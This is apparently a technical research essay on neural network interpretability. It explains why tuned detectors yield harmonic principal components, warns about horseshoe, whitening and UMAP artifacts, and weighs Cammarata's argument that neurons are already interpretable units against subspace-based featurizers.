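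Cⱼₖ = average over θ of f(θ − θⱼ) f(θ − θₖ) = c(θⱼ − θₖ).

Each entry of C depends only on how far apart the two preferred orientations are, so each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number wrapping round to the front. This makes C a circulant matrix.

The principal components are the eigenvectors of C. If we multiply row j of C by a wave with entries cos ωθₖ, we get

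Σₖ c(θⱼ − θₖ) cos ωθₖ = λ_ω cos ωθⱼ, with λ_ω = Σₖ c(θₖ) cos ωθₖ.

The result is the same wave multiplied by a number, so the wave is an eigenvector. (The sine terms that would shift the wave cancel, because c has the same value for a gap in either direction.) The sine wave of the same frequency is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue. The principal components of these neurons are therefore sines and cosines, whatever the tuning curve looks like.

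The tuning curve determines only how much variance each harmonic gets. If f is symmetric, we can write it as f(δ) = Σ f_ω cos ωδ, and with enough neurons the share of harmonic ω is f_ω² divided by the sum of all these squares. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of s radians, f_ω² is proportional to exp(−ω²s²). Narrower tuning curves spread the variance over more harmonics:

| Standard deviation of the tuning curve | Harmonic 1 | Harmonic 2 | Harmonic 3 | Harmonic 4 |
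|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40° | 79.8% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 20° | 43.4% | 30.1% | 16.4% | 7.0% |
| 10° | 21.2% | 19.3% | 16.6% | 13.4% |
| InceptionV1's raw response | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |

With only one adjustable number, a width of about 20 degrees, the calculation comes close to the shares of variance that Fel and colleagues measured in the network's raw response. This doesn't prove that InceptionV1 works this way. Its curve detectors leave gaps in the circle, the layer contains many other neurons, and the real response has about 6% of its variance above the fourth harmonic, compared with 3% in the calculation. But each imaginary neuron only detects curves near one orientation, and none represents a second or third harmonic as a separate feature.

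No single width fits the block's own shares of variance. A width of 36 degrees gives the right ratio between the first two harmonics, but gives the third 3% of the variance instead of 12%. The block is a linear function of its input and can pass on some harmonics more fully than others, so the raw response is the fairer comparison.

Pixels would produce harmonics too. When a drawing rotates about its centre, all pixels at the same distance from the centre go through the same sequence of brightness values, each starting at a different point. They therefore meet the assumptions of the calculation exactly. Applying the same analysis to the pixels would show how much the network has changed the balance between harmonics, which is more informative than showing that harmonics exist.

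### What the published baseline rules out

The appendix of *Structuring Sparsity* includes two null baselines, which use artificial inputs to show what the block would output if the network had no higher harmonics. When the input contains only the first harmonic, the output is 100% first harmonic. When random noise is added, the real second and third harmonics are about 470 and 310 times as large as those in the output.

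These factors are less impressive than they look. The drawings covered 1,800 orientations, enough to distinguish 900 harmonics, and the noise spreads its variance evenly over all of them, so each harmonic gets little. The imaginary detectors with a 40-degree tuning curve would also exceed this baseline by a factor of about 460 at the second harmonic. So the baseline shows, as Fel and colleagues claim, that the harmonics aren't noise or a product of the block, but it can't distinguish a deliberate code made of harmonics from a row of ordinary detectors.

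Researchers could build a stronger baseline by fitting a smooth, single-peaked tuning curve to each curve detector, simulating the layer's responses from these fits, and running them through the same block. Any harmonic that is clearly stronger in the real network would need an explanation other than these tuning curves.

### Horseshoes

A property with two ends, such as the sun's height from the horizon to overhead, produces a related pattern. If each unit responds to a limited range of the property, the leading principal components are roughly half a wave and a full wave. With x running from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, they follow cos πx and cos 2πx. But

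cos 2πx = 2 cos²(πx) − 1,

so plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. Statisticians call this the horseshoe effect.

The activations in this example lie on a bent path, and a linear method can't have bent them. But only one property varies along the path. The second axis has the same value at both ends of the scale and a different one in the middle, so someone could easily label it "extreme versus moderate" and count it as a second concept. The arc formed by DINOv2's segmentation atoms may be a horseshoe of this kind.

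### Made-up categories

High-dimensional spaces can also make arbitrary sets of points look organised. The clearest demonstration concerns language models. In 2024 Park and colleagues reported geometric patterns among related concepts, such as "animal" and "mammal", in the vectors a language model uses to score possible next words. Some directions in the concept hierarchy were perpendicular, and sets of categories, such as kinds of animal, formed the corners of polytopes.

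*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* uses the original code to repeat the analysis on concepts that shouldn't show this structure. In a set of emotions, words for joy were almost perpendicular to the direction for sadness, although opposites should point in opposite directions. Five nonsense categories, one of which includes "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", also had perpendicular directions and formed polytopes. The animal categories did the same when random vectors replaced the model's trained ones.

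The perpendicular directions come partly from a step called whitening, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. If there are at least as many dimensions as vectors, whitening can make all the vectors exactly perpendicular. For example, if a language had only six words, represented in six dimensions, and we called three of them "bleggs" and the other three "rubes", these invented categories would satisfy the predicted relationships perfectly. Real models have more words than dimensions, so the result is only approximate, but random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

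The polytopes are even easier to explain, because a random point in a high-dimensional space almost never falls inside the convex hull of a few others. Any list of a few dozen categories will therefore look like the corners of a polytope. A reader of the critique added that the mammal words had helped determine the "animal" direction, so they were bound to score highly on it.

Finding that ten archetypes are the corners of a polytope would not support the Minkowski hypothesis for DINOv2, because ten random vectors are too. The dictionary results are more convincing. Chance would produce nearly perpendicular atoms, but Fel and colleagues compared their atoms with random directions and highlighted the clusters and opposed pairs that chance doesn't explain.

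### The untrained network as a control

Random weights are a useful control for images as well. Fel and colleagues cite earlier work finding that some popular heat-map methods for explaining vision models give much the same picture after researchers randomise the model's weights, so those maps can't be showing what the model has learned.

Some measurements of shape have passed this test. The hump in intrinsic dimension across the layers of VGG-16 appeared only after training, and so did the strong curvature in the last layers of the networks that Kaufman and Azencot studied. The lighting blocks in DINOv3 need the same control. A vision transformer starts by applying a linear map to each patch's pixels, so even with random weights, the average brightness of a patch corresponds to a direction in the first layer. An untrained network might therefore track luminance fairly well. It seems less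 likely to separate a cast shadow from a dark surface, so the shadow block is probably the better test of what DINOv3 has learned.

### What a UMAP plot leaves out

Researchers often display activations or dictionaries with UMAP, a method that arranges points on a flat page so that neighbours stay close together. It first links each point i to its nearest neighbours. The strength of the link to neighbour j is

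exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the points, ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, and σᵢ is a local scale that makes the links from i add up to a fixed total. UMAP then looks for positions on the page that reproduce these strengths.

If we stretch a well-separated cluster to ten times its size, d, ρ and σ all become ten times larger, so the link strengths don't change. A tight cluster and a diffuse one can therefore look equally large in the plot. The gaps between clusters are also unreliable, because UMAP links each point to only a few neighbours and uses little information about points further away.

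Some shapes can't be shown faithfully on a flat page, whatever the method. A sphere has to be torn to lie flat, so a concept whose values form a sphere, such as the direction a surface faces, would look like a sheet with edges or several separate pieces. Fel and colleagues describe another problem, which affects methods designed to recover a single manifold. If each activation is the sum of a point on one circle and a point on another, the activations together form a doughnut-shaped surface. A successful plot would show the doughnut, but the reader would still have to work out that it was made from two circles.

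UMAP plots can suggest ideas, but a claim about shape needs measurements from the original space. For a loop, researchers could check that activations occur all the way round it and that few lie near its centre. They could also make the same plot for a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance.

### Would another run find the same units?

If an SAE's atoms were units of the network, retraining the SAE should find the same atoms. *Archetypal SAE* found that small changes in the training data can produce considerably different dictionaries, and curved concepts are one possible reason. If atoms are evenly spaced around a circle, rotating them together leaves the average error the same, so two runs can settle on different rotations.

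How much the two runs appear to disagree depends on n, the number of atoms in each. In the worst case, the atoms of one run fall halfway between those of the other, and the closest pairs have a cosine similarity of cos(π/n). That is 0.71 for 4 atoms, 0.92 for 8 and 0.99 for 24. An analyst who counts atoms as matching above 0.95 would then find no matches with 8 atoms per run and a match for every atom with 24, although the network contains the same circle in both cases.

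It makes more sense to compare the spaces that groups of atoms span. If D and E are blocks from two runs, each with b perpendicular directions of unit length as its rows, their overlap is

‖DEᵀ‖² / b,

where ‖DEᵀ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of DEᵀ. This is 1 if the blocks span the same subspace, however their axes are rotated, and 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular. The ten block-sparse featurizers that Jerpelea and Ananthram trained on artificial data did learn broadly similar blocks.

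A method can return the same wrong result every time, so stability alone doesn't show that a shape belongs to the model. Principal component analysis gives identical axes whenever we run it on the same noise. Restricting atoms to averages of real activations makes a dictionary more stable, but it does so by limiting the possible results. Finding the same subspace with new images and in newly trained copies of the model would be stronger evidence. This test is hard to pass, since the viewpoint geometry Chen and colleagues measured varied considerably even between identical training runs of DINOv2.

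### The case for single neurons

A featurizer isn't necessary if the network's own neurons are already good units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata argues that they mostly are, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. The essay matters here because he led the original work on curve detectors and later co-wrote *Structuring Sparsity*.

The essay re-examines the evidence that turned many researchers away from studying neurons. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. The most famous example is an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks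 Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

This explanation is plausible, and more useful than "cats and cars" because it makes predictions about new pictures. However, Cammarata arrived at it by looking at the same pictures it has to explain, and "pointed" can describe many shapes. Researchers tested the curve detectors more strictly, using artificial drawings. A similar test with plain V shapes at different angles and widths, without any cats or cars, would show whether the shape alone is enough.

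Cammarata also revisits a circuit he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought this stored the car feature for later layers to recover. He now says no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

Cammarata's most substantial evidence on vision comes from retraining InceptionV1. The original network's last layer contained almost no neurons that people could interpret. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the network has newer architectural features but the same size and training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller networks used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and didn't combine unrelated concepts in one neuron. If independent raters agree, this would be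 good evidence that the original's neurons were hard to interpret because of its architecture. It would also mean that findings about the original InceptionV1 may not apply to better-designed networks.

He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts to detect new patterns during training that are related to those it already detects. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Patterns several steps apart can look unrelated, even though each step made sense.

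### What do the audit figures measure?

Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He describes the audits behind these estimates as preliminary and says the numbers depend on how many weak activations we include and what we count as one job.

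The blogger thezvi points out that the 90% isn't comparable with the 1.7% from a 2023 OpenAI project, though news reports often compared them. In the earlier project, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each neuron in GPT-2. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, these explanations captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. A neuron can easily have one main function and still fail that test, because its weaker activations may contain much of the variance.

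Cammarata has since returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools. Hindustan Times reports that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error for 500 neurons is about four percentage points either way. GPT-2 XL hasn't changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% comes entirely from the tools and the criterion, which shows how much an interpretability score can depend on the method.

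According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also worries that a partial explanation can't guarantee safety, because a neuron with a harmless label could still combine with others to do something harmful. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. This needn't contradict the 90%, since labelling a neuron explains little of what the network computes with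 it.

In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used tests that depend less on judgement. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its sub-networks for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected sub-networks, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, which a second model used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The comparison passages were random text, so a description such as "boats" would pass even if the neuron responded only to the Titanic. In the harder task of simulating a neuron's activity word by word, the descriptions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

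Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic. They also include baselines that use random directions, which is the right control because an agent's success with real neurons would mean little if it could describe random mixtures of neurons almost as well.

Later studies of neurons have mixed results. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons in language models contribute to the output. One neuron helps to produce the name "John" in two facts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote a Gospel, so it has the same effect on inputs that look unrelated. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 models need per token to keep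 the increase in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models get larger, but the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Explanations of single predictions therefore get longer as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to label.

These audits cover language models, so they provide only indirect evidence about DINOv2 or DINOv3.

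### One code in two bases

Cammarata treats the neuron as the unit, while *Structuring Sparsity* treats the subspace as the unit and regards the choice of axes within it as arbitrary. For curve orientation, the two descriptions can be exactly equivalent. List the responses of n evenly spaced detectors as a vector a, and let F be the matrix whose rows are the sine and cosine waves, together with a constant row for the average, all scaled to unit length. The harmonic coordinates are then

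h = Fa.

The rows of F are perpendicular, so F only rotates or reflects the space. This preserves all distances and angles, and therefore the curvature and both kinds of dimension. No measurement of the shape alone can show whether the network "really" uses neurons or harmonics.

The detector and harmonic descriptions are convenient for different purposes. With a 20-degree tuning curve, a detector responds at more than a tenth of its peak over only about a quarter of the circle, so a few neurons describe each orientation. Almost all the harmonic coordinates are nonzero at every orientation, but four harmonics (eight numbers) account for about 94% of the variance in the raw response, however many neurons there are.

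The network's computation does distinguish between the bases, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons have inputs (1, −1), the ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate to axes along the neurons' sum and difference, the coordinates are (0, 1.41), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The ReLU is therefore simpler to describe in terms of neurons than harmonics. Weights between layers that depend only on the difference between two preferred orientations are simpler to describe in terms of harmonics, because they scale each harmonic separately but mix many neurons. A full account of the circuit may well need both descriptions.

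This also weakens one argument in *Structuring Sparsity*. Fel and colleagues attribute the many SAE atoms on the curve to the featurizer rather than the network. But InceptionV1's own curve detectors divide up the circle in much the same way, and no featurizer produced them. The paper also cites Sengupta and colleagues, who showed in 2018 that localised responses that tile a manifold are optimal for a network that preserves similarities. The network itself could represent orientation by tiling, with the SAE reproducing that tiling more finely.

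Gorton's results also fit both readings. Her SAE found atoms for orientations that no single neuron detects, which seems to count against treating neurons as the units. But if two neighbouring detectors both respond partly to an orientation between them, the population already represents it, and the extra atom just covers another section of the circle.

The circle would still be necessary even if each neuron responded to only one feature. If a detector responds at half its maximum, the curve could be turned to either side of the preferred orientation, or it could be at the preferred orientation but fainter. Only a comparison with other neurons can distinguish these cases. The curve's angle is therefore a property of the group, even when "detects curves near 30 degrees" is a complete and accurate label for a single neuron.

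The two accounts may describe different parts of a transformer. The neurons in the companion paper are the hidden units of MLP layers, where a nonlinear function acts on each unit. The blocks in DINOv3 come from patch tokens at the end of the network, where there are no such neurons. Each MLP neuron adds its own fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the token, so a group of neurons with simple roles could together produce a curved surface.

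### Experiments that could separate the accounts

Researchers could test whether the curve block contains everything the network uses to represent orientation by changing the curve detectors' activity while keeping the block's coordinates fixed. This is possible because the block has only 16 directions in a layer with 480 neurons. If the block is complete, the curve-sensitive neurons in the next layer should keep the same preferences. A change in those preferences would show that the curve detectors contain something the block leaves out.

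Retraining would show whether the choice of axes is arbitrary. Researchers could train InceptionV1 ten times and record the preferred orientations of its curve detectors. If the subspace is the basic unit of representation, the orientations should vary freely between runs while the circle stays the same. If the same orientations recur, individual neurons matter more than they would if every rotation of the circle worked equally well. Horizontal and vertical lines are especially common in photographs and could favor certain orientations, so researchers would need to rotate the training images randomly.

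Neurons that respond to two opposite orientations offer a third test. Fel and colleagues think these neurons read the second harmonic. If so, removing that harmonic from their input should weaken both response peaks about equally. If recursive generalisation is the explanation, one peak should appear first in training and the other should grow later. If the network had packed two unrelated orientations together, the angle between the peaks should vary widely from neuron to neuron rather than cluster around 180 degrees.

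In DINOv3, researchers could calculate how much each MLP neuron adds to the lighting block as the sun moves around a rendered object. If a few neurons contribute and each responds to a limited range of sun positions, the result would support both accounts, because the neurons would perform the computation and the block would describe their combined output. If hundreds of neurons contribute and none has a recognisable role in lighting, the block would be the more useful unit.
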